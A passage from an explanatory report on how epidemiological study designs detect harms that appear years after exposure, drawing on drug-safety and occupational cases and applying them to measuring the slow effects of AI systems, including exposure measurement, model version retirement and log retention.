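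The date when a harm becomes detectable can also be mistaken for the date when it begins. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) used British medical records to estimate when researchers could have detected the link between rofecoxib and cardiovascular events. The link became statistically significant only in the drug's third year on the market, but the estimated risk was 1.48 times that of past users in the second year and 1.46 times in the third. The danger had not grown between those years, but there were more patients to measure it in.

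*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* used records from several European countries in a similar exercise and found a strong signal within months of the drug's arrival in 2000. Its estimate, 4.5 times the expected rate, is so far above the British estimate that some of the increase may reflect who was taking the drug. Researchers in both studies also had the advantage of knowing which drug and disease to check.

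In the dispute over formaldehyde and leukaemia, researchers used a claim about latency to support a link rather than to limit it. A long-running National Cancer Institute study of American factory workers found an association between high peak exposures and leukaemia, but the association weakened as the study went on. The researchers suggested that leukaemia follows its cause fairly quickly, so the later years of follow-up would dilute a real effect. In *Is exposure to formaldehyde in air causally associated with leukemia?*, Rhomberg, Bailey and colleagues (2011) called this a "post hoc" explanation and argued that results support a hypothesis less strongly if it was adjusted to fit them than if it was stated beforehand.

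Rhomberg and colleagues worked for Gradient, a consulting firm, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that formaldehyde does cause leukaemia. But the statistical point Rhomberg and colleagues made is sound. Suppose a researcher studies a harmless exposure and tries ten latencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. An explanation fitted afterwards may still be correct, and leukaemia does follow radiation within a few years. But to test the explanation, researchers would have to fix the latency first and then check it on workers whose results they had not yet seen.

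### How long detection usually takes

The best-known figures for drugs come from Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% of the treatments had at least one major safety event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and 59 public safety communications. Fricker, a reporter for the medical news site ecancer, gives the median time from approval to the first event as 4.2 years.

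The figure includes the time that regulators took to act, so it is not a median latency. Some of the harms were also rare rather than slow to appear. MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind an approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, so they miss both rare and slow harms.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 69% later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. These figures look much worse than those from Downing's team, which did not count additions to the list of warnings and precautions. Most of the actions in the newer study were such additions, and at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, would qualify under the narrower definition.

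The same study suggests that looking for harm uncovers more of it. Of the 13 drugs the FDA approved on condition of further studies that included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. However, the FDA may have required those analyses because it was already worried about the drugs.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) distinguished the wait for a first report of harm from the wait for action. The table shows the median for each.

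| Interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Deaths did not reliably speed up the withdrawal of drugs. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of deaths. For 47% of those launched after 1950, the withdrawal came more than two years after the first reported death, and this delay had not consistently shortened in sixty years.

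First reports of harm seem to come sooner for newer drugs, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. But part of the improvement must be an artifact, because their larger study covers withdrawals only through 2013. It could include a drug launched in 2003 only if someone had discovered its harm within ten years. If that drug also causes a disease that takes thirty years to develop, the disease will not affect the figures until the 2030s.

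All these figures omit harms that nobody detected. The evidence for 71% of the withdrawals was no better than case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. Doctors write up what strikes them as strange, so the list probably contains too many strange reactions and too few increases in ordinary diseases. The count also depends on what doctors already suspect. Greenberg and Davies (1974) found clusters of mesothelioma in parts of Britain where industry used asbestos, but could not tell whether asbestos explained the clusters or whether doctors there were more alert to the disease. Downing told Brennan that his study could not show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of safety problems.

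### What AI harms usually lack

Herbst needed only forty mothers because the cancer was so rare. Seven cases of a disease that a hospital has never seen before are a strong lead. Seven extra heart attacks would not stand out at a hospital that treats 500 in an average year, because chance alone typically moves the total by about 22.

Most of the slow harms that people fear from AI are more like the heart attacks. Loneliness, weak writing and poor judgment have many other causes, and no examination can show that a chatbot was responsible. Insecure code is an exception. Software companies usually keep a dated history of every change to their code, and the same unusual flaw in fifty of those histories would stand out much as the DES cancers did.

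When the outcome is common, investigators need good records of exposure and a comparison group. AI companies may hold better exposure records than Herbst had, since a log of conversations is more reliable than a mother's memory of a drug she took twenty years earlier. But companies can delete the logs or refuse to share them. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI systems to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The essay recounts that toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont saw signs of liver damage in rats around 1961, and that the company suppressed the evidence. When a company refused Selikoff its records, he could turn to a union, but there is no similar membership list for chatbot users.

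A comparison group also gets harder to find as a technology spreads. In the 1950s most pregnant women did not take DES, so Herbst could find mothers who had given birth in the same week and had not taken it. People who still avoid AI in a few years' time may differ from everyone else in age, work and attitudes, and any of those could explain a difference in their skills or friendships. Comparing light users with heavy users avoids some of this problem, but it misses anyone who was harmed and has already stopped using AI. Similarly, asbestos workers used to tell visitors about the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party, but this left out the workers who had died.

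The successful investigations also relied on people who saw the evidence in the course of their work, such as factory inspectors, pathologists and the staff of the joint registries. A surgeon who replaces a failed hip files a report, but nobody has a comparable role when an AI user's judgment slowly worsens.

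## Which study designs can detect a delayed effect?

Herbst found the cause of the DES cancers partly by luck, because a patient's mother asked the right question. To look for a delayed harm deliberately, researchers compare people who have used a product with people who haven't, for longer than the harm takes to appear. Study designs differ mainly in where the comparison comes from and how long it can last.

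### More people or more time

Suppose that 2% of people a year have some bad outcome, such as losing a job, and that using an AI system doubles this rate, but only after nine months of use. Researchers follow a group of users and an equal number of non-users. After 12 months, 2.0% of the non-users have had the outcome, compared with 2.5% of the users. The users' figure is the sum of 1.5% from nine months at the ordinary rate and 1.0% from three months at the doubled rate.

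The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two percentages and d is the difference between them. The factor 15.7 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Length of follow-up | Non-users with the outcome | Users with the outcome | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
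| 9 months | 1.5% | 1.5% | No number is enough |
| 10 months | 1.7% | 1.8% | 97,000 |
| 12 months | 2.0% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 24 months | 4.0% | 6.5% | 1,250 |
| 36 months | 6.0% | 10.5% | 590 |

The longer study also requires less observation in total. Following two groups of 13,800 people for one year takes 27,600 person-years of observation, while following two groups of 590 for three years takes about 3,500. In the one-year study, three-quarters of the observation happens before the system has any effect.

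However, researchers have to stay in touch with participants for three years. If 40% drop out for reasons unrelated to the harm, each group has to start with about 980 people instead of 590. Dropout is a bigger problem if the harm itself makes people leave.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the product, so any other difference between the groups is accidental. This allowed the APPROVe trial to show that rofecoxib itself was causing heart attacks. A randomised trial can detect a harm with any delay, provided that the trial outlasts the delay and the two groups get different treatment until the end.

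An AI trial would struggle to meet the last condition. An employer could assign an assistant by lottery, but employees who didn't get one might not wait three years to use one. If 40% of the comparison group uses a similar product from the start, that group's 36-month figure rises from 6.0% to 7.8%, and the trial needs about 1,800 people per group instead of 590. People who were given the assistant may also stop using it, which would further shrink the difference between the groups.

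Trials often report a single hazard ratio for the whole follow-up, which can hide a delay. In the example, the average over 36 months is 1.75, although the true ratio is 1 before month nine and 2 afterwards. Researchers can calculate a separate ratio for each year, but these can also mislead. In a large trial of hormone therapy, the estimated hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2010 that such a fall can occur even if the treatment never becomes protective. If the treatment harms the most vulnerable women first, those left in the treated group are less vulnerable than those left in the placebo group.

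*Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by simulation and found it unlikely to account for so large a fall. The late figure was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.14. In the simulations, the loss of vulnerable people caused little distortion when fewer than 15% of participants had the outcome, but more when the outcome was common. In one scenario, where half the participants had ten times the usual risk and 57% of all participants eventually had the outcome, a true doubling of risk looked like an increase of about 50%. A trial of AI and loneliness would be closer to that scenario than a trial of AI and psychosis, because loneliness is more common.

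### Online experiments

Technology companies constantly run randomised trials, called A/B tests, but most last only days or weeks. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google extended these tests to slower effects. The team wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them all, including good ones.

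To measure a slow change in people's habits, Google treated two groups differently for months and then showed both the same advertisements. Any difference in clicking during this *post-period* had to come from what people had experienced earlier. Running the test for longer did not isolate the change in habits, because showing more advertisements also changes the number of clicks at once. This immediate effect drifts with the seasons and with software updates, and the drift can be larger than the change in habits.

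A post-period gives no result until the treatment ends, so the team added another comparison. Each day it drew a fresh sample of people who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. This sample and the long-term group were then both seeing the new version and differed only in what they had seen before. Comparing them let the team watch habits change while the experiment was still running.

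These studies typically lasted about three months. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, even though short tests might have favoured showing more.

The same idea would suit a study of AI and skills. One group would write with an assistant for months while the other wrote without one, and then both would write unaided. Any gap between the groups in the unaided period would reflect how using the assistant had changed the writers. But three months of treatment cannot reveal a harm that takes nine months of use to develop, and an unaided period that starts and ends too early would miss a harm that is still forming.

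For slower harms, a company can keep a *long-term holdout*, a small random share of users who stay on the old version for a year or more after everyone else has switched to the new one. Because the group on the new version is so large, the holdout needs only about half the number in the table, or roughly 7,000 people at 12 months and 300 at 36 months. Either number is a tiny share of a popular product's users. The company would still have to ask people about their jobs or friendships, because usage logs don't record these, and it cannot stop the holdout group from using a competitor's model.

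An experiment that randomly assigns individual users also misses harm to anyone else. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that experiments on users are a poor way to measure how a change affects advertisers or publishers. Likewise, an experiment on doctors who use an AI summary would also have to follow their patients.

### Cohorts

In a *prospective cohort study*, researchers record who is exposed, without influencing people's choices, then track what happens to everyone in the study. They can study exposures that would be unethical to assign, and several outcomes at once. But they have to wait for the harm to appear, and people who choose to use a product may differ in other ways from those who don't.

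Researchers can use old records to study a delayed effect without waiting years for it to appear. Grosche, Kreuzer and colleagues (2006), in *Lung cancer risk among German male uranium miners*, studied 59,001 former employees of an East German mining company, with an average follow-up of 30.5 years and only 5.3% lost to follow-up. They assembled the group retrospectively, so the study did not have to take thirty years. If AI companies have kept dated records of use since 2023, researchers with access to them could start today with more than three years of follow-up. The records would also have to show which system each person used, which is difficult when the system keeps changing.

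### Case-control studies

Cohort studies are inefficient for rare outcomes. If the outcome in the worked example were a hundred times rarer, a three-year cohort would need about 64,000 people in each group. A *case-control study*, such as Herbst's, starts with people who have the outcome (cases), finds similar people who don't (controls), and compares their past exposure. If half the population used the AI system, about 64% of the cases would be users. Roughly 200 cases and 200 controls would be enough to detect this excess, however rare the outcome. The cases still have to come from a population of well over 100,000, but researchers need the exposure histories of only 400 people.

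Long delays weaken case-control studies by making exposure histories unreliable. In *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, Ockleford, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of pesticides, whose chronic effects may take decades to show, for the European Food Safety Authority. They named poor measurement of exposure as the main weakness and also criticised the frequent use of case-control studies instead of prospective ones. In a case-control study, people who know they have a disease may try harder to remember past exposures than healthy people do.

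Researchers can avoid much of this by drawing cases and controls from a cohort whose exposure was recorded at the time. *Latency Analysis in Epidemiologic Studies of Occupational Exposures* (Langholz, Thomas and colleagues, 1999) used this design with 2,704 uranium miners in the western United States. It compared each of 263 miners who died of lung cancer with up to 40 others who were still alive at the same age.

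### Which exposure counts?

In most of these designs, researchers have to decide which part of a person's past could have caused the outcome. A *lag* leaves out exposure that is too recent to have caused it. With a nine-month lag, a user counts as unexposed for the first nine months of use. An *exposure window* also leaves out exposure that is too old, so that only use between, say, one and five years before the outcome counts.

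Assuming a lag that is too short or too long makes a real effect look smaller. In the worked example, with equal groups and 36 months of follow-up, the correct lag of nine months gives a rate ratio of 2.0. Assuming no lag lowers the ratio to 1.75, because the first nine months, before the risk rises, are counted as exposed time. Assuming a 24-month lag lowers it to 1.6, because 15 months of doubled risk are counted as unexposed time.

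Researchers who don't know the right lag may try several and keep the one that gives the largest effect. *Lagging Exposure Information in Cumulative Exposure-Response Analyses* shows that this can exaggerate the effect, and that keeping the best-fitting lag can make the result look more precise than it is. Even a carefully chosen lag understates the effect if latency varies between people, as it nearly always does. The paper recommends estimating the spread of latencies and the size of the effect together.

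Langholz and colleagues took a similar approach with the miners, who had inhaled radon, a radioactive gas. They gave each year's exposure a weight that depends on how long ago it happened:

effective dose now = sum over past years of (dose in that year × weight for the time since)

The weight given to an exposure rises linearly over time to a peak and then falls linearly to zero, and the data determine when it peaks and when it reaches zero. A study that adds up a person's total exposure gives every year the same weight. For AI, counting total hours of use would give an hour three years ago the same weight as an hour last week.

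The miners' relative risk of lung cancer rose for about 8.5 years after radon exposure and returned to background by about 34 years. An exposure of 100 units raised the risk by 74% at the peak and, under the fitted curve, by about 41% after 20 years and 12% after 30. A study that examined miners only in the first two years after exposure would have detected less than a quarter of the peak effect, and one that began 35 years after exposure would have found no effect.

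The timing is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the peak runs from 1.5 to 15.5 years. The return to background at 34 years is an average over different ages, and past exposure lost its effect much faster in men over 60 than in younger men. Among the German miners, Grosche and colleagues found that the risk per unit of exposure was highest 15 to 24 years after exposure. If two large studies of the same gas and the same cancer disagree this much, nobody should expect to know the right window for a new AI harm in advance.

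Very long lags can matter too. *Ischemic Heart Disease in Workers at Mayak PA* studied workers at a Russian nuclear plant and found no significant link between external radiation and new heart disease in women at any lag shorter than 30 years. Thirty years was the longest lag compared, so the best lag might be longer.

Langholz and colleagues warn against simply averaging the time from exposure to disease among known cases. The average leaves out any harm that takes longer to appear than researchers have been watching, as with the drug withdrawals in the previous section.

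### Staggered introduction

New technology rarely reaches every region or firm on the same day, so researchers can compare early adopters with later ones. Suppose half of a company's offices get an AI assistant in January and the rest get it a year later. Researchers calculate how much the outcome changed in each half, then subtract one change from the other. Lasting differences between the offices cancel out, as do events that affect all of them equally. Because whole offices change together, this design can also detect harm to colleagues who never use the assistant.

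If a harm starts nine months after an office gets the assistant, the rate rises at month 9 in the first half of the offices and at month 21 in the second half, which gets the assistant at month 12. The useful comparison therefore runs from month 9 to month 21. If researchers stop at month 12, they find a ratio of 1.25 for the year instead of 2. Researchers could also wrongly treat the two halves as equally exposed from month 12, although only the first half shows harm until month 21.

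If induction periods vary, the useful period has no clear start or end, and offices that adopt an assistant only a few weeks apart may leave nothing to compare. The offices also need to have had similar trends before adoption, and they may not have if managers introduce an assistant first where work is already going badly.

### People as their own comparison

The *self-controlled case series* compares different periods in the same person's life instead of comparing different people. Researchers include only people who had the outcome and check whether it happened more often soon after the exposure than at other times. Farrington introduced the design in 1995, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, and researchers first used it for vaccines.

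If researchers observe each person for 100 days and the risky period is the 10 days after a vaccination, a harmless vaccine should have a tenth of the events in that period. If 20 events out of 100 fall there, the estimated relative rate is

(20 / 80) × (90 / 10) = 2.25

Traits that stay the same in a person, such as genes or temperament, cannot distort the result. The method is also attractive for AI because, as Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) write in *Core Concepts*, it is useful when a campaign soon reaches everyone and leaves no unexposed group.

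The method works only if the effect is short-lived and the outcome has a clear date. Bots and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 vaccines and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in which the risky period ran from day 4 to day 42. The method might detect a burst of hospital admissions in the weeks after people start using a companion chatbot. It would be poor at detecting a slow loss of judgment, which has no date of onset. If the raised risk begins after nine months and never ends, the method compares a person's earlier life with their later life, and age and everything else that changed in between can distort the result.

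The outcome must also not affect the exposure. *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies* (Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington, 2026) considers people who postpone a vaccination because they have just been ill. In its example of a harmless vaccine, there is no bias if everyone still gets vaccinated within the study. If the postponed vaccinations fall after the study ends, the vaccine appears to raise the risk by 12.5%. Researchers can correct this by leaving out the days just before vaccination, but doing so unnecessarily makes the vaccine appear to lower the risk by 11%. Longer observation reduces the bias. The same problem arises when sick leave delays an office worker's access to an AI assistant. The bias could be larger with companion chatbots, because a personal crisis may be the reason someone starts using one.

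### Testing reports as they arrive

Safety agencies can't always wait for a study to finish. In *sequential testing*, analysts compare the number of cases so far with the number they would expect, repeat the test every week or month, and raise an alarm if the count crosses a threshold. Testing many times at the usual 5% level would produce too many false alarms, so analysts set the thresholds in advance to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole series at 5%. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that testing can start as soon as data arrive, whereas a traditional cohort must first reach its planned size. The paper recommends a large cohort study afterwards, because early tests can adjust for few other differences between people.

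In a small example from Silva and Maro (2026), *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, analysts watch each vaccinated person for a risky period of 28 days and then a control period twice as long. If the vaccine is harmless, a third of the cases should fall in the risky period. After four cases, the analysts raise an alarm only if all four fall in that period, which has a 1.2% chance by luck. After seven cases, they raise an alarm if at least five do. The total chance of a false alarm over both tests is 4.9%.

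The method assumes that old data stay the same, but they often change. If doctors later find that one of the first four cases belongs in the control period, the alarm is based on three cases out of four. The probability of getting at least three by chance is 11%, more than twice the limit for the whole series. Silva and Maro propose making the thresholds strict enough from the start to allow for a stated number of corrections. Developers would need something similar, since an investigation may show that a flaw first blamed on an AI assistant was a programmer's own mistake.

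*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), written by Pfizer employees, reviewed 18 studies of this kind. All 18 concerned vaccines, and 15 tested weekly or monthly. The review explains that vaccine reactions tend to come soon after the dose and within a known period, unlike cancers or kidney damage, which take months or years to appear. Health records also arrive late, and some American studies waited 12 weeks for them to become nearly complete. Early alarms can be false. Tests of the shingles vaccine Shingrix at first indicated a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the increase did not last.

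User growth would hide a delayed AI harm from this kind of test. If a product's user base doubles every six months and nobody leaves, only 35% of its users have been using it for more than nine months. A harm that doubles users' risk after nine months would then raise the overall rate by just 35%. Analysts could avoid this by grouping users by start date and testing each group separately.

### Four errors

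**Harmed people stop using the product.** Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion chatbot, it makes 100 of them lonelier, and 80 of those 100 delete it. A survey of the 920 remaining users would find 20 harmed people, or about 2% instead of 10%. Studies of uranium miners had the same problem, because sick men left the mines while healthy men stayed and accumulated more radon exposure. Keil, Richardson and Troester estimate in *Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in the Colorado Plateau Uranium Miners Cohort* that ignoring this bias made the effect of radon on lung cancer deaths look 39% smaller.

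Ordinary statistical adjustment for employment does not fully correct the bias that arises when sick workers quit, because past exposure affects whether a man keeps working, which in turn affects his later exposure. Keil and colleagues used a method designed for this kind of feedback. A lag also helps, because it leaves out the period in which sick people have already quit. But *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* states that even a 21-year lag does not account for workers who left earlier than that. That study also missed anyone who left within three years, because it included only people who had worked at least that long. AI researchers can avoid that gap by enrolling people when they first sign up and continuing to contact those who quit.

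**Users differ from non-users beforehand.** Companion chatbots, for example, may attract people who are already lonely. Randomisation prevents such differences. Without it, researchers can use the delay to check for them. If a harm takes at least nine months to appear, users and non-users should have the same rate of it during the first nine months, so a gap in month two must have another cause.

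**Society also changes during the delay.** A school might find that pupils write worse essays than they did before AI tutors arrived, but phones, teaching and the exams may have changed too. Record-keeping can also change. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an American system that researchers first tried on two whooping cough vaccines whose risks they thought they knew. The older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. Recorded seizure rates had been rising strongly over time, probably because data collection had improved. A comparison group from the same period helps researchers avoid mistaking such changes for a delayed effect, and this matters more when the latency is long because more can change.

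**No unexposed group remains.** Even people who never open a chatbot may read AI-written emails or work with colleagues who use one. Researchers can compare heavy users with light users instead, but only if use varies enough. If everyone starts in the same year and uses the system for the same number of hours a day, researchers can't separate its effect from other changes over time, or the effect of recent use from that of earlier use. A company or government that wants a comparison later has to arrange it before release, by staggering access or keeping a holdout group without access.

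| Design | Latency it can handle | Rare outcomes | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Any that the trial outlasts, usually a few years at most | Poor, unless very large | Needs them throughout |
| Experiment with a post-period | Weeks to months | Good with millions of users | Needs them until the treatment ends |
| Long-term holdout | Months to a few years | Limited by the size of the holdout | Needs a small group that stays on the old version |
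| Prospective cohort | Years to decades, with an equal wait | Poor, unless very large | Needs them, or wide differences in use |
| Cohort from old records | As far back as the records go, with little wait | Good if the records cover many people | Needs them in the records |
| Case-control study | Years to decades, if exposure histories survive | Best | Needs them among the controls |
| Staggered introduction | Best when the delay is known and the gaps between groups are long | Poor, unless the groups are large | Needs them only until the last group is exposed |
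| Self-controlled case series | Days to weeks, with a short-lived effect | Good | Needs none, but needs unexposed time |
| Sequential testing | Days to weeks in its usual form | Good with many users | Can use past rates instead |

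## How can exposure to an AI system that keeps changing be measured?

All of these designs depend on knowing who was exposed to what, and when. Researchers had to estimate how much radon each uranium miner breathed in each year, which was hard even though radon itself did not change between 1950 and 1980. An AI assistant's developer can replace the system behind it several times in two years while keeping the same name. AI also affects many people who have never used a chatbot.

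### Ambient and personal exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research to cover exposure among people who don't use AI. *Ambient exposure* is the pollution in shared air, and *personal exposure* is what an individual breathes in. For AI, personal exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure occurs whether or not people choose it, for example when an algorithm ranks the posts they see, sets their place in an emergency department's queue or assesses their insurance claim.

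The two kinds of exposure overlap. Someone who scrolls through health advice that an algorithm picked has both at once, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike smog, ambient AI exposure has no location. One update can change it for millions of people in different countries on the same day, so researchers may find no unexposed town to compare with an exposed one.

Measuring personal exposure well would require more than counting hours of use. For each person, Parikh and colleagues would record access to AI, which tools the person uses, how intensively, for what purpose, and how much the person depends on them. At the institutional level, they would record the law, the platform's own rules (on safety filters, for instance), and the properties of the model, including how often the developer updates it.

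They illustrate the individual measures with a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, of whom 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among people without a high-school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Since educated people also tend to be healthier, a comparison of users with non-users that ignored education would make AI look good for health. About 17% of all respondents used AI for health, compared with 30% of Black adults and 9% of Hispanic adults, though these subgroups were small. The survey did not track respondents' health, and Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. Companies' own logs can't replace such a survey because they leave out everyone who doesn't use the product.

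AI can enter a health study in four roles, and researchers have to handle each differently:

- As an **exposure**, it is the suspected cause, like a teenager's companion chatbot in a study of depression.
- As a **confounder**, it distorts a study of something else. A recommendation algorithm may affect both how people use social media and how they feel, so a study that ignores it may blame the wrong thing.
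- As a **mediator**, it passes on the effect of an earlier cause. If income buys better AI tools and those give better health advice, adjusting for AI use would hide part of the effect of income.
- As an **effect modifier**, it changes the strength of another effect. Good diagnostic software might make a doctor's inexperience less dangerous.

Parikh and colleagues describe the mediator and modifier roles as hypotheses that still need direct evidence.

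### When one person's use affects another

Standard methods assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. AI often violates this assumption, because algorithms learn from what some people do and change what others see. Suppose 4% of people would become depressed without AI. With AI, 6.5% of users become depressed, and so do 5% of non-users, because AI changes what appears in their feeds. A study that compares users with non-users would find a difference of 1.5 percentage points, although AI has added 2.5 points to users' risk and 1 point to non-users'.

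To recover the missing part, researchers have to compare whole groups, such as countries with different rules. Parikh and colleagues suggest this, and also suggest using sudden policy changes as natural experiments. Both methods are harder to use when the harm takes a long time to appear, because more other things change in the meantime.

Another standard assumption is that everyone who gets a treatment gets the same one. A chatbot that adapts to its user violates this assumption, because two people who talk to it every day may have very different conversations.

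### A proposed study of teenagers

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether sustained chatbot use leads to depression in adolescents. The researchers would enrol people aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression and measure their chatbot use over 12 months. They would use phone logs as well as the teenagers' own reports, because people misjudge how much time they spend online. The outcome would be a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

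The outline lists three difficulties. Teenagers who are already heading towards depression may turn to a chatbot for support, time with a chatbot replaces time spent on something else, and the chatbot changes between measurements. The outline does not specify how long to follow the teenagers after the 12 months, which would matter a great deal for a harm with a long induction period.

### Which version?

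Developers retire models on a published schedule. The table gives some dates for the *API*, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page, and the starting dates come from the models' technical names.

| Model | Dated version | End of API service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
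| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

Models leave the ChatGPT app much sooner than the API. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-5 from the app in February 2026, after about six months, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5.1, after about four months. Existing conversations move to a successor automatically. At that pace, someone who has used the app for two years has used four to six versions, perhaps without noticing. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites reports that model lifecycles have shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12. The developers' dates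 suggest that 6–12 months is too short for the API but, if anything, too long for the app.

A version's name is also not enough to identify the system a person used. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 28 May 2026 the company changed GPT-5.5 Instant to sound more natural in everyday conversation, but kept the name. In a study of loneliness, that change could matter more than any other.

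Mixing versions together can hide a harmful one. Suppose a quarter of a product's users mainly used a version that raises the risk of some outcome from 4% to 8%, and the other versions are harmless. Among all users the risk is 5%. By the formula in the previous section, researchers need about 550 people per group to detect the harm if they know which version each person mainly used, and about 6,700 if they don't. If they find an effect in the mixture, they still won't know which version caused it. If everyone started on the same day and moved through the same versions, researchers could not separate the versions' effects even with perfect records, so they also need people who joined late or left early.

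Other companies' products add more uncertainty. Kim searched public code for changes that replaced a retired model, and estimates that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Some applications had failed silently in the meantime, including one that identified every dog as a golden retriever. A model's retirement date therefore doesn't show what an application's users were getting. But Kim also found that 94% of the replacements required a change to the source code, where the programmers had written the model's name. If the code is public, its dated history can show which model an application called, and from which day.

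Researchers could instead define exposure by what an AI system tells people, much as nutritionists measure salt intake in grams, regardless of brand. In *AI Epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes rating each AI recommendation for risk, accuracy and fit with guidelines, and recording whether the expert who received it overruled it. These records stay comparable when an institution changes models. However, they cover only the qualities someone thought to rate, and an expert cannot overrule a recommendation because of harm that nobody can see yet.

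### Records as stored blood

Medical researchers freeze blood samples so they can later test them for something nobody suspected at the time. Researchers studying mesothelioma used the London Hospital's old tissue samples in this way. Doing the same for AI requires three kinds of record. Interaction logs show who received what, and version histories show which system produced it. Preserved model weights let researchers run the old system again and test it for a fault nobody had thought of while it was in service.

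Researchers who had a model's weights but not its logs could prove that it gave dangerous advice, but could not find the people who followed it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, point out that repeating a study requires the original prompt and settings as well as the weights. For a chatbot, the prompt and settings include the developer's hidden instructions and the chatbot's filters.

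The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems (appliedAI Institute). Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, according to a guide to the Act by the software company Flux Point Studios.

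Six months is too short for most of the harms discussed here. If a harm takes two years to appear on average, with an exponential delay, 78% of cases will appear after the six-month minimum has passed. In the example of the stolen customer records, the developer learned of the flawed code three years after it went live, and a six-month log would have been deleted thirty months earlier. If a harm takes at least nine months to form, a rolling six-month log will, when the harm appears, cover only use that was too recent to have caused it.

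The Act sets a minimum, so a provider could argue that a system with slow effects needs a longer period. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duty until December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companion chatbots and general assistants mostly fall outside the high-risk category.

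In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. The promise does not include access to the stored models. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and says only that it hopes to make past models available again. The promise also lapses if the company fails, when outside investigators might need the weights most. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

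Loss of access to models already hampers research. Wolfrath and colleagues examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 42% of these mentions, the model had been retired by publication or was due to be retired within two years. They excluded papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and readers of those papers cannot tell which model was used.

Models with published weights avoid this problem because anyone can store a copy, and Wolfrath and colleagues recommend them for work that others will need to repeat. But their use is the hardest to log, because people can run them on their own computers without leaving a central record.

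### The privacy objection

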